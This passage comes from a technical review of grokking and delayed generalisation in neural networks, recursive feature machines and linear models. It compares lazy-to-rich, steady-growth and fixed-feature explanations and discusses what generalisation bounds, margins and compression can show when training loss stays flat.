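Another approach is to compare the features of models with the same loss. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated artificial text from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They trained models with 2 million to 730 million parameters to fill in missing words, until the loss was close to this minimum. They then tested the features on other tasks, such as identifying a hidden grammatical category, often after refitting.

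After the loss levelled off, further training improved accuracy on these tasks by 1.6% in one setting and 4.0% in another. The supply of text was unlimited, so training and test loss were practically the same. This is the closest result in language modelling to Mallinar and colleagues' result, though the features became more useful for other tasks, not for the one the model was trained on.

The researchers also trained a model with an extra objective designed to make it worse at other tasks. The table compares this model with an ordinary model of the same size and with a lookup table whose features are the true probabilities of the missing word.

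| Features | Pre-training loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Model with the extra objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| True probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The true probabilities have the lowest possible loss but are the least useful features for both tasks.

Training can keep changing a language model after its loss reaches the minimum, because text is unpredictable. If a missing word is "red" half the time and "blue" half the time, the best prediction gives each a probability of 0.5 and still has a loss of 0.69. Each example pushes the weights towards predicting the word that appeared. These pushes cancel on average, but they keep the weights moving, much as artificial label noise does in the theory of Damian and colleagues.

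Liu and colleagues proved that stochastic gradient descent starting at such a minimum drifts towards flatter ones, provided that the learning rate is very small and the minima form a smooth, connected set. In their experiments, flatter models also did better on other tasks. They proved this link only for a toy language of matching brackets. Many networks predict a missing bracket in this language perfectly, some of them from random features, but the flattest have the features needed to count unmatched brackets in any sequence.

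The loss in the experiments may not have been exactly flat. The ordinary model in the table was still 0.008 above the minimum, so its loss could have fallen slightly as its features improved.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, made a similar comparison on real text, with models of up to 4 billion parameters. They varied the strength of weight decay during pretraining and then fine-tuned each model on new tasks. For a 1-billion-parameter model with a long training run, weight decay of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 gave validation losses of 2.609, 2.621 and 2.706. The two models with the higher losses did noticeably better after fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks.

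Linear probes for a text's sentiment and topic also tended to be more accurate in models with stronger weight decay. Han and colleagues changed the weight decay themselves, so they can attribute the better results to it, but not specifically to better features, because weight decay also changed the attention matrices and reduced overfitting. Models with lower loss still tended to do better overall. The comparison is between finished models, so it shows that loss is an imperfect guide to features, but not that features improve while the loss of one model stays flat.

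### Mice that kept training

In *Do Mice Grok?* (2025), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues looked for the effect in animals by reanalysing recordings that Berners-Lee and others published in 2023. Four mice had learned to distinguish one target odour, a mixture of three chemicals, from hundreds of mixtures containing none of the three. They licked to one side for the target and to the other for the rest. Their performance levelled off near the maximum after eight days, but training continued for about 18 more. During this extra period, electrodes recorded roughly 15 to 20 neurons per mouse each day in the posterior piriform cortex, a brain area that processes smells.

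Kumar and colleagues calculated the average correlation between the neurons' responses to the target and to the other odours. A more negative value means the two classes are further apart.

| Mouse | First three days of extra training | Last three days |
|---|---|---|
| Q | −0.04 | −0.49 |
| R | −0.12 | −0.55 |
| S | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| T | −0.28 | −0.69 |

The classes moved apart in three mice and slightly closer together in the fourth. The researchers also refitted a linear classifier to each day's recordings. Its accuracy rose over the extra training, as did the average distance from its boundary to the closest 1% of trials. In the original study, mice with more extra training tended to do better on difficult new odours that shared one chemical with the target.

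The mice's behaviour plateaued in accuracy; nobody can measure a mouse's loss. The mice still made occasional mistakes, which could have driven further learning. Their confidence may also have grown without changing which way they licked. In an artificial network that Kumar and colleagues built to imitate the task, training with cross-entropy kept widening the margin after the network classified every training example correctly, and the test loss kept falling. When they used a loss that becomes zero once the margin reaches a fixed size, the margin and the test loss stopped changing at about the time the training loss levelled off. This explains the continued learning in the network, but it does not show that the brain has a similar objective.

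The recordings have other limits. Each day's recording sampled different neurons, so the daily results were noisy and the researchers smoothed them. They dropped the last few days for mouse T, when the classifier's accuracy fell far below chance although the mouse was still performing well. They had no recordings from the first eight days, so they could not compare the later changes with those of initial learning. They counted spikes in the last half-second of the response period, so the activity could partly reflect the choice to lick left or right, and not just the odour.

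Nobody intervened in the neural activity, so the data cannot show whether the separation helped the mice with new odours. They also cannot show whether the extra training caused the separation, because drift or growing familiarity with the procedure could also have changed the responses. Kumar and colleagues propose an experiment with several target odours, recordings from the first day and occasional difficult test odours throughout. This would show whether generalisation improves while performance on the training odours is level. Experimenters would also need to compare these mice with others that stopped training once they had mastered the task, to find out whether practice is responsible. They would need to disrupt the separation to find out whether it matters for behaviour.

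## Rival explanations of the delay: a late switch, steady growth, or fixed features

Researchers disagree about why, in grokking, test accuracy rises long after the model has fit the training data. One explanation is that the features stay almost fixed at first and change late. Another is that they improve from the start but affect test accuracy only once they are good enough. A third is that the features never change, and the delay occurs because a model can take a long time to find the right weights for them. If the third explanation covered every case, delayed generalisation would not be evidence of hidden feature learning.

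### A late switch from lazy to rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute the delay to a late start in feature learning. (Kumar and Bordelon also led the later study of mice.) Near its starting weights w₀, a network's output is approximately

f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

where ∇f(w₀, x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. While this approximation holds, training is lazy. The gradients act as fixed features, and with squared loss the network learns the same function as a kernel predictor built from its initial neural tangent kernel (NTK). On this account, a network that groks first fits its data in this way and generalises poorly because its starting features do not suit the task. It generalises once its weights have moved far enough for the features to adapt.

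The scale of the output affects how long the lazy phase lasts. For example, a model might have one weight w, which starts at 1, and an output of α(w² − 1), which has to reach a target of 1. The slope of the output with respect to w is 2αw, and it serves as the feature. If α = 1, the weight must grow to 1.41 to fit the target, which changes the slope by 41%, but if α = 100, it must grow only to 1.005, which changes the slope by 0.5%. A network with a large output scale can therefore fit its data with hardly any change in its features. Large starting weights have the same effect.

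Kumar and colleagues demonstrated the switch on a task with D-dimensional inputs, where the label is proportional to the square of the input's component along one direction. The network's starting features favour linear functions, so a lazy network would need roughly D² examples to learn the square, while a network that learns features needs only about D. With a number of examples between the two, the network can fit the training data early and generalise late. With far more examples, training and test loss fall together, with no delay.

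One experiment used plain gradient descent without weight decay. The test loss first rose as the network moved towards a linear fit to the labels. It fell only after 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, when the hidden weights began to line up with the relevant direction. The overall size of the weights grew during training, so shrinking weights cannot explain this delay.

Lowering α shortened the delay and eventually removed it on this task, on images of handwritten digits, and in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had used for modular addition. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues changed only the labels. They ranked the possible patterns of labels by how easily the initial NTK could learn them, and trained the network on one pattern at a time. The network generalised immediately on pattern 1, after a delay on pattern 70, and never on pattern 100.

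*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proved that weight decay can end the lazy phase abruptly. The theory covers smooth networks whose output scales as a fixed power of the weights. Training starts from very large weights, α times a fixed vector, and uses weak weight decay λ. At first the weights shrink to about αe^(−λt) times that vector and hardly change direction. While αe^(−λt) is large, a tiny change of direction is enough to fit the data, so the network behaves like a kernel predictor.

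The factor reaches 1 at time (log α)/λ, which is about 4,600 for α = 100 and λ = 0.001. Around then the network leaves the lazy phase and moves towards solutions with a large margin relative to the size of their weights. For very large α, this change is quick compared with the wait before it. Halving λ or squaring α doubles the wait.

In experiments on addition modulo 97, larger starting weights and weaker weight decay both delayed the jump in test accuracy, as the theory predicts. Without weight decay, the network still generalised eventually, but without a sharp jump.

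A late switch need not improve generalisation. Lyu and colleagues also constructed data on which the early kernel solution generalises but the later solution does not. Test accuracy was perfect at first and then dropped suddenly, an effect they call misgrokking.

The experiments with α show that the speed of feature learning controls the delay, but they don't show that feature learning starts late. At any finite α, the features begin to change at the first step. Lowering α would shorten the delay even if the features improved slowly but steadily throughout training.

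### Steady growth from the first step

Mallinar and colleagues argue for steady growth. The features of their Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) changed gradually while the test loss was flat, so they conclude that grokking in an RFM has no lazy phase. They saw no significant evidence of a late switch in their neural networks either. They add that an RFM groks even though it has no network weights and does not use gradient descent. An explanation that relies on weight size or a particular optimiser therefore cannot account for grokking in general.

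An RFM could hardly have a lazy phase, because it replaces its whole feature matrix at every iteration. Whether its features grow steadily depends on the measure. They improved late when measured by how well a model refitted on them predicts.

The argument about generality refutes the claim that a switch from lazy to rich training explains every case of grokking. It also counts against steady growth as a general explanation, since models whose features never change can grok too. But grokking can have more than one cause. The RFM proves that a delay does not require a lazy phase, yet laziness may still play a part in neural networks, where changing the output scale changes the delay.

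### Slow learning before the jump

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues tested the late switch more directly in *Two Speeds of Learning*. They divided each network into its readout and everything before it, which they call the encoder. Their tasks were addition modulo 113, combining permutations of five objects, and sparse parity with three relevant bits out of 40.

Their main measure of the encoder is the critical dimension. To compute it, one projects the encoder's activity onto random subspaces of different sizes and checks whether a linear boundary can still separate the classes. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which the classes are separable half the time. A low value means the classes stay separable under most random projections.

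This is a stricter test than finding the best boundary. Suppose two classes have centres at 2 and −2 along one axis, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary classifies 97.7% of points correctly, however widely the classes spread along a second axis. If the points are projected onto a line at 45 degrees to both axes, accuracy is still 97.7% when the standard deviation along the second axis is 0.1, but only 58% when it is 10.

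The critical dimension fell gradually. Depending on the task and architecture, roughly 20% to 80% of its total fall on training examples came before test accuracy began to rise, as did 5% to 50% of its fall on test examples. If the features had stayed fixed until a late switch, the critical dimension would have stayed near its starting value until then.

The figures for test examples are better evidence, because memorising the training examples could separate their classes. The low end, 5%, is close to what a late switch predicts. Both ranges also include the time before the networks had fitted their training data, so they may overstate how much the features improved during the delay. The results rule out a strict late switch, in which the features do not change at all until grokking begins. Kumar and colleagues also describe the delay in terms of how fast features are learned, which is compatible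 with slow early learning.

Chou and colleagues think that the readout delays generalisation by adapting to the training data before the encoder is ready. They measured how closely the similarities between examples in the encoder's representation match the similarities between their labels. Before grokking, the match was much better on training examples than on test examples. This gap closed as the networks generalised, and it was much smaller in comparison runs that did not grok. However, the measure uses only the features and the labels, not the readout's weights, so the gap could equally mean that the features were specialised to the training examples.

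They also re-examined a well-known case of grokking on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Ziming Liu and others had produced it in 2022 by multiplying a network's starting weights by more than four and training on only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. Kumar and colleagues had treated it as lazy training because lowering α removed the delay.

Chou and colleagues found that the features in this network got worse before test accuracy rose. The critical dimension increased, and the accuracy of a linear probe fell. The network also had a much larger gap between training and test accuracy than the probe did, which suggests that its readout had overfitted. Final test accuracy was only about 80%, although a support vector machine can reach nearly 98% on MNIST. With ordinary starting weights and more data, the delay disappeared and the features no longer deteriorated. The comparison changed the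 starting weights and the amount of data together, so it doesn't show which one was responsible. But the original case fits neither a late switch nor steady growth, because the features changed early in training and got worse.

### Delays without any feature learning

*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) found a delay in linear regression, which only reweights its inputs. Gradient descent corrects the weights fastest along directions in which the training inputs vary most. Errors along directions in which the training inputs hardly vary add little to the training loss, so this loss can be tiny while those errors remain. New inputs vary equally in all directions, so the same errors add much more to the test loss.

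Suppose the training inputs have variance 1 along one direction and 0.01 along another, and the weights start with an error of 1 in each. In suitable units of time, the squared errors shrink as e^(−t) and e^(−0.01t). Levi and colleagues count an answer as correct if it is close enough to the true value. The table uses a tolerance of 0.1.

| Time | Training loss | Test loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
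|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.90 | 71% | 8% |
| 200 | 0.001 | 0.14 | 99% | 21% |
| 500 | 0.00007 | 0.007 | 100% | 78% |
| 700 | 0.000009 | 0.0009 | 100% | 99.9% |

From time 10 onwards the test loss falls at a constant relative rate, yet most of the rise in test accuracy comes after time 200. Levi and colleagues conclude that the jump in accuracy is an artefact of the tolerance, since nothing in the model changes when its error crosses that threshold.

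The delay is longest when the number of inputs is close to the number of training examples, because the examples then hardly vary along some directions. If r is the ratio of inputs to examples, r is below 1 and η is the learning rate, the delay is approximately

log(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²).

Raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 makes it about 80 times as long.

Other linear models have a delay that does not depend on a tolerance. Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, analysed a classifier that chooses a class by the sign of w · x + b. On their data the best boundary has b = 0. Late in training, the examples nearest the boundary dominate the updates, and if most of them belong to one class, they push b away from zero.

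The classifier recovers because w keeps growing while b stays bounded. But w grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving the relative effect of b requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million. The delay can occur without weight decay or large starting weights.

*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) describes another delay without regularisation, which occurs in logistic classification when the training data fall just short of the threshold of linear separability, where learning becomes very slow. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports delays in linear models and in Gaussian processes, a kind of kernel method. Adding irrelevant inputs lengthened these delays. However, the Gaussian processes are closer to an RFM than to a model with fixed features, because tuning their settings changes the kernel.

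Weight decay can also cause a delay when a model has more features than training examples. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved this for ridge regression (linear regression with weight decay) on any fixed set of features that can express the true rule. The training data determine only part of the weights, and gradient descent corrects that part quickly. The other part has no effect on the training outputs, so only weight decay changes it, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at every step. Until this part is small, it causes errors on new inputs. Musat's two-weight model works the same way.

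With 100 examples, 1,000 random features, η = 1 and weight decay λ = 0.0001, the bounds imply that the training loss falls below 0.01 within roughly 1,500 steps, while the test loss stays above 0.01 for at least 12,000 steps. If the weight decay were ten times weaker, the 12,000 steps would become 120,000, but the bound on the time needed to fit the training data would not change.

The delay depended on these settings in a similar way when Xu and colleagues trained both layers of a ReLU network. In Pracher and colleagues' theory of feature learning, the delay also scales inversely with ηλ, but they note that Kim (2026) derived the same scaling for a linear model. We therefore can't use the scaling to tell whether the features changed.

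Xu and colleagues also object that nobody had rigorously proved that a switch from lazy to rich training causes grokking. In their view, Lyu and colleagues' theorem does not prove this, because it does not guarantee that the late solution is the best one or that it generalises.

Fixed features are nevertheless an unlikely explanation for grokking on modular addition. An exact kernel fit contains none of the leftover weights that cause the delay in ridge regression. An RFM makes such a fit at its first iteration, before it has learned any features, but its test accuracy at that point is close to zero, so removing the leftover weights is not enough if the features are unsuitable.

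### Learning a feature without generalising

A model may also have learned a useful feature and still perform badly on test examples. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, separate the two events in a model simple enough to solve. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1. One input, the core feature, equals εy, where ε is small. The other d inputs, z, are random noise unrelated to the label. The model multiplies the core feature by two learned weights, u and v, and adds a weighted sum of the noise. With θ = εuv, its output is

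θy + w · z.

The ideal solution is θ = 1 and w = 0. Test accuracy is Φ(θ/‖w‖), where ‖w‖ is the length of w and Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below s.

When training examples outnumber noise inputs, training has a fast stage and a slow one. The noise weights w quickly fit as much of the labels as possible. The core weight θ grows slowly because its signal is weak, and w shrinks as θ grows. With n examples, d noise inputs and no weight decay, ‖w‖ is then about (1 − θ)√(d/(n − d)). For n = 400, this gives the following test accuracies.

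| Core weight θ | 360 noise inputs | 395 noise inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 91% | 67% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 98% |

With 395 noise inputs, a model whose core weight is 80% of its ideal value is still wrong on a third of new examples.

The separation can be permanent. When the number of noise inputs is close to the number of examples, some strengths of weight decay let θ approach 1 but hold ‖w‖ at a fixed size. If that size is 2, accuracy levels off at Φ(0.5), or 69%. If there are more noise inputs than examples, the noise weights can fit every label on their own. No error then remains to train the core weight, so weight decay shrinks it to zero and accuracy ends at chance.

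In this model, a late switch and steady growth may also be two descriptions of the same process. Without weight decay, once the noise weights have settled, θ/(1 − θ) grows by a constant factor per unit of time. θ takes about as long to go from 0.01 to 0.09 as from 0.09 to 0.5. On a linear scale, θ appears to start growing late, but on a logarithmic scale, θ/(1 − θ) grows steadily from the beginning. Gning and Dohmatob suggest that the switch from lazy to rich training may reflect a similar difference in speeds.

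The model describes how a learner comes to rely on a feature that is already available. It does not cover how features are discovered, because the core feature is one of its inputs.

### Measurements that tell the accounts apart

All three accounts are compatible with a late jump in test accuracy and with a delay that grows as weight decay gets weaker, but they imply different results on two other tests.

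| Test | Late switch | Steady growth | Fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track the features on held-out examples | Little change until late | Improvement throughout | No change |
| Train only the readout, on the starting features | No generalisation | No generalisation | Generalisation after a delay |
| Weaken the weight decay | Longer delay | Longer delay | Longer delay |

Tracking the features requires at least two measures, one of how much they have changed and one of how useful they are for a refit. The RFM shows how much these measures can differ. Tracking must also start at the first step and use a stated scale, because the same growth can look early or late depending on the plot.

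Training only the readout tests whether the features need to change. Xu and colleagues did this with random, frozen features and a target consisting of a single ReLU unit, and the model still generalised after a delay. Kumar and colleagues ran nearly the same test by making α very large, which keeps the features almost fixed. The final test performance was then poor, so feature learning was necessary on their task.

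To distinguish a late switch from steady growth, experimenters would have to intervene during the delay. They could hold the features fixed for the first half of the delay and then let them change. Generalisation should come later if early improvements matter, and at nearly the same time if only a late switch does. The weights would have to keep shrinking in the meantime, because in the theory of Lyu and colleagues this shrinking ends the lazy phase. In the theory of Pracher and colleagues, the delay is shorter when the kernel is better suited to the task at the start of the slow phase, and their early intervention on the kernel supports this. Early changes can therefore matter, but the intervention does not show that ordinary training makes them.

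## What bounds on test error can say when training loss does not change

Mallinar and colleagues wrote that existing generalisation theory does not easily explain their result. Whether they are right depends on what one wants from a theory. A theory might guarantee that the current model's test error lies below some figure, explain why training arrives at one zero-loss solution when many others fit the data equally well, or forecast when test error will fall. Bounds on test error can sometimes provide the guarantee and help a little to explain the choice of solution, but they are unsuited to forecasting.

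### A bound that does not move

In a common form of generalisation bound, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of n training examples,

test error ≤ training error + √((C + log(1/δ)) / 2n).

Error here means the share of wrong answers, and C measures complexity. The simplest choice for C is the logarithm of the number of models in the model class, which is the set of models the method could produce.

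For addition modulo 61, a model is in effect a table of 3,721 answers, one for each pair of inputs. There are 61^3721 such tables, so C is 3,721 × log 61, or about 15,300. With half the pairs as training data and δ = 0.05, the bound on test error is 203%, which is uninformative because error cannot exceed 100%.

A smaller class would lower this figure, but the figure would still be the same at every iteration of a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), because the class, n and δ are fixed and the training error is always zero. Over the same iterations, held-out accuracy rises from near zero to 100%. Every bound that uses one fixed class has this defect, however tight it is.

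These bounds also concern the error over the whole distribution the training examples are drawn from, which here is the full addition table. A model that fits the half of the table it was trained on and gets the rest wrong therefore has an error of 50%. The RFM that Tomàs and colleagues trained on all pairs of different numbers got all 61 held-out pairs wrong, but those pairs make up only 1.6% of the table. The bounds do not apply to this experiment anyway, because its split was not random.

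### Models that can fit anything

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Chiyuan Zhang and others, 2017) showed that image networks that generalise well can also fit random labels almost perfectly. Zhao explains that this is a problem for a more refined bound, which measures how well the class of models can match random labels on typical data instead of counting the models. If the class can match any labels, this measure takes its worst possible value.

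The first kernel of an RFM has the same flexibility. With the quadratic kernel and M equal to the identity, a pair's similarity is 4 with itself, 1 with a pair that shares one number in the same position, and 0 with any other pair. The resulting matrix is always invertible, so the predictor can fit any labels. The range of labels a method can fit is therefore a poor guide to how well it will predict. But the random-label experiment compares models trained on different labels, so it doesn't explain why two models that fit the same labels, a few iterations apart, differ so much on new examples.

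Restricting the class to models that the method would produce from typical data may not help. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) proved this in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, using data in which a few inputs carry the label and many others carry noise. Consider a linear classifier whose weights are the sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label. On a training example, its score for the correct answer might include 1 unit from the informative inputs, 4 units from the example's own noise, because that noise is part of the weights, and a small random amount from the noise of other examples. On a new example, the score includes only the 1 unit and the small random amount, so the classifier is nearly always right.

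Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes the scores to about 1 − 4 = −3, so the classifier gets all the reversed examples wrong. But the reversed training set is just as likely to be drawn as the original. A bound that holds at once for every model the method might produce must therefore allow a gap of nearly 100%, even though the true test error is close to zero.

This argument explains why some bounds remain useless after a model has generalised. The difficulty is different during the plateau of an RFM, because the test error itself is high.

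Research on benign overfitting studies models that fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reproduces the effect with a polynomial of degree 150 and a heavier penalty on higher powers. The polynomial uses low powers for the pattern in the data and high powers only for what is left over, so it can have zero training loss and low test error. Modular addition has no label noise, however, and the first perfect fit of an RFM predicts very poorly. Benign overfitting describes the good fits, but not how a method gets from a bad fit to a good one.

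### Complexity that depends on the solution

Wilson argues that the problem is measuring the whole class. One can instead assign each model h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights summing to at most one, and set C = log(1/P(h)). The bound then depends on which model training finds. If all weights are equal, it reduces to the bound for a fixed class, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes.

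Suppose that, for addition modulo 61, half the weight is shared equally among the 3,721 rules of the form ua + vb and the other half among all possible tables. The table an RFM produces at its first iteration follows none of these rules, so C is still about 15,300 and the bound is 203%. Once the RFM's answers agree with a + b everywhere, C is log(2 × 3,721), or 8.9, and the bound is 5.7%. Because the training error is zero, a sharper version without the square root also applies and gives 0.6%.

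The training loss is zero in both cases, but the bound goes from useless to tight. Existing theory can therefore certify a model that has generalised, even though its training loss never changed. However, this works only if someone chose to favour linear rules before seeing the data. The bound also drops only when the answers match a rule exactly, so partly formed features do not lower it.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from a single model to a distribution Q of models, chosen after training. The complexity term is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from the prior P, which measures how much the data have changed the distribution. If many neighbouring models perform equally well, Q can cover all of them, and the complexity term does not include the information needed to specify one exactly.

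For large networks, a practical approach is to give more weight to models with shorter descriptions and use the size of the compressed network as an upper limit on C. Wilson reports that Lotfi and others used this approach with a network of millions of parameters to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Such results support Wilson's conclusion that understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalisation.

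This defence is an incomplete reply to Mallinar and colleagues. Wilson sets grokking aside, saying that researchers do not usually treat it as inconsistent with generalisation theory, and lists representation learning among the things that do make deep learning distinctive. The bounds also hold whichever model training finds, so they do not explain why training finds one with a large weight. Wilson cites evidence that larger networks tend towards more compressible solutions, but calls the reason an open question.

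Stability bounds concern the training method instead of the model. They depend on how much higher the loss on an example is when the method trains without it. Zhao proves that the average of this difference equals the expected gap between test and training loss. When the training loss is zero, the average difference is therefore the expected test loss. The identity holds at every iteration of an RFM, but it only restates the test loss.

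### A norm that falls at zero training loss

For kernel predictors, the usual measure of complexity is the norm. A predictor Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) has the squared norm Σ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), where the sum runs over all pairs of training inputs. If the kernel was fixed in advance, the textbook bound on the gap between test and training error grows in proportion to

√(squared norm × average kernel size / n),

where the kernel size at an input x is k(x, x). The norm alone would be misleading, because multiplying the kernel by 10 divides the squared norm by 10 and leaves the predictions unchanged.

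In the RFM example with one training point, (2, 1) with label 2, this product can change while training loss stays at zero. In the first iteration, M is the identity, so k(x, x) at the training point is 4 + 1 = 5. The weight α is then 2/5 = 0.4, and the squared norm is 0.4² × 5 = 0.8. If the coordinates of new inputs are independent, with mean zero and variance one, the average kernel size is the sum of the diagonal of M, which is 2, so the product is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

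| Iteration | Squared norm | Average kernel size | Product | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.33 | 0.062 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 0.005 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The product falls along with the test loss, although the training loss is zero in every row. It falls only because the average is over new inputs. At the training point, the squared norm times the kernel size equals the squared label, 4, at every iteration.

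A falling product also does not guarantee a falling test loss. If the true rule were y = 2x₂, the product would take the same values while the test loss rose from 3.2 towards 5. With one training point, the bound is far too loose to rule this out.

### The kernel has already used the data

A more serious objection to this calculation is that the textbook bound requires a kernel chosen before anyone sees the training data, but from the second iteration onwards an RFM's kernel depends on the training labels.

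Ignoring this requirement leads to absurd results. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that any learning algorithm becomes a kernel method if the kernel may depend on the data, for example by taking k(x, x′) = f(x)f(x′), where f is the trained model. The squared norm of f is then 1, and if its outputs are all +1 or −1, the average kernel size is also 1. With 1,000 training examples, the √(1/1,000) term in the bound is about 0.03, even if f has memorised the training labels and guesses on all other inputs.

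One remedy is to learn the features from some examples and fit the predictor to others. According to Cheng and colleagues, Zhu and others (2025) proved guarantees for an iterative kernel method that uses fresh examples at each iteration. This would take a lot of data for modular addition. The RFMs trained modulo 97 needed about a quarter of the table, but if ten iterations split half the table between them, each would get only 5%.

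The other remedy is to add the length of M's description to the complexity term. For p = 61, M has 7,503 free entries. At eight bits each, describing them would alone raise the bound above 300% with half the table as training data. But 63 numbers are enough to describe the finished matrices, because their off-diagonal blocks are circulant and their diagonal blocks contain only two distinct values. Describing these numbers would add about 31 percentage points to the bound, before counting the predictor's own complexity. Such a bound could fall as the features improve, but only once the stripes were regular enough to describe as stripes. It also requires knowing in advance to assign stripes a short description.

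### Guarantees for learned features

A theorem can also bound the error in the features without first bounding the error in the predictions. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) does this for targets that depend on a few hidden input directions. The first kernel fit mainly captures the simplest part of the target, but its average gradient outer product (AGOP) already identifies the relevant directions, even though the prediction error can still be large.

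For example, let t be the input's coordinate along a hidden direction, with mean zero and variance one, and let the target be t + (t³ − 3t)/√6. A fit that captures only the linear part leaves a squared error of about 1, half the total. But the fit's slope points along the hidden direction, so the next kernel can give that direction more weight. Useful features can therefore provably come before accurate predictions. This theory does not cover modular addition, because the features that RFMs learn there do not reduce to a few directions.

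Mohamadi and colleagues proved a limit on how well kernels fixed in advance can learn modular addition itself. If a kernel treats all numbers alike, as the one-hot encoding does, addition is exactly as hard for it as any version of the task with the numbers relabelled, and no single kernel can do well on all of them. Its expected squared loss is therefore at least half that of a model that always outputs zero, unless the training data cover at least some constant fraction of the addition table.

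The limit applies to the first iteration of an RFM, though the theorem does not specify the fraction. It does not apply to later iterations, whose kernels depend on the data. This helps explain why the features have to change. Mohamadi and colleagues note, however, that a model can have a large squared loss and still classify perfectly, so they have not proved a limit on accuracy.

For networks with one hidden layer of squaring units, they proved that far fewer examples can be enough. The guarantee depends on the normalised margin, which is the smallest margin on any training example divided by the cube of the largest weight. Scaling up all the weights does not change this ratio, because the network's output scales as their cube. If the ratio is within a constant factor of its maximum, the test error is at most of order √(p^(5/3)/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. The share of the table needed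 for training therefore shrinks as p grows, halving each time p grows eightfold.

This result describes how the data requirement grows with p, but it cannot guarantee low test error for networks of the size that researchers train. Even if every hidden constant were one and the logarithmic factors vanished, the bound on test error would be 71% for p = 61 with half the table as training data. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10% would require p to be at least a million, even with the whole table as training data.

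### Which solution has the largest margin?

Margins also bear on why training reaches one solution rather than another. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) worked out which networks with one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) squaring units have the largest normalised margin on the full addition table. In every network with the largest margin, each active unit responds to a wave of a single frequency, and every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one unit. Networks without this structure can also fit the whole table, but with smaller margins.

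Wei and others had earlier proved that, as a penalty on the weights shrinks towards zero, the networks that minimise cross-entropy loss plus the penalty approach the largest margin. Morwani and colleagues also trained networks with a small penalty, and the networks' margins approached the predicted maximum.

Margin maximisation is the best available explanation of why a network ends up with wave-like features when other features fit the data as well, but it has limits. The proof uses a different measure of weight size from ordinary weight decay. When Morwani and colleagues trained ReLU networks with an ordinary penalty on squared weights, the strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90% of each unit's input weights, not all of them. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed relied on five of its 56 frequencies, whereas the theorem requires all of them. An RFM fits the training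 data exactly under squared loss at every iteration, so the AGOP update determines which solution it reaches, not a growing margin. Mallinar and colleagues call margin maximisation a promising direction but do not think it has yet yielded a general principle.

Neither of these studies shows whether the normalised margin rises before, with or after test accuracy. Morwani and colleagues trained on the whole table, so there were no unseen pairs to test on. Mohamadi and colleagues tracked the neural tangent kernel rather than the margin, and found that it changed mostly after the networks had fitted their data, which supports the lazy-to-rich account.

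### Compressed size during grokking

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) tracked the complexity of small transformers throughout grokking by measuring how far they could compress them. The transformers were learning arithmetic modulo 113. The researchers rounded the weights to a grid, replaced weight matrices with simpler approximations where this saved space, and compressed the result with an ordinary file compressor. They searched for the settings that gave the smallest file while changing the loss by less than 1.

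The compressed size of regularised networks rose while they memorised the training pairs, peaked, and then fell as test accuracy rose. Networks without regularisation never generalised, and their compressed size stayed high. Compressed size therefore changes along with test accuracy and gives little advance notice. The pattern depends on a good compression method. With rounding alone, it disappeared for addition and subtraction in the networks trained with weight decay. Without any simplification, the compressed size barely changed during training.

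None of the resulting bounds fell below 100%. The addition networks trained on about 2,550 pairs, so a useful bound would require compressing a network with some 200,000 weights to below roughly 7,300 bits. Storing 2,550 arbitrary answers between 0 and 112 takes about 17,400 bits, so a network that has only memorised its training answers could never be compressed that far. A network that computes the sum could be in principle, since the rule is short, but nobody has done it.

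### Flatness and clustering

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, compared two other measures, neural collapse and relative flatness, in a two-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic. Neural collapse is the tendency of a network's last hidden layer to map all examples of a class to nearly the same point. They measured it by dividing the spread within classes by the squared distance between class centres. Relative flatness combines the curvature of the loss with the size of the final layer's weights, so rescaling individual units does not change it. Low values mean a flatter solution.

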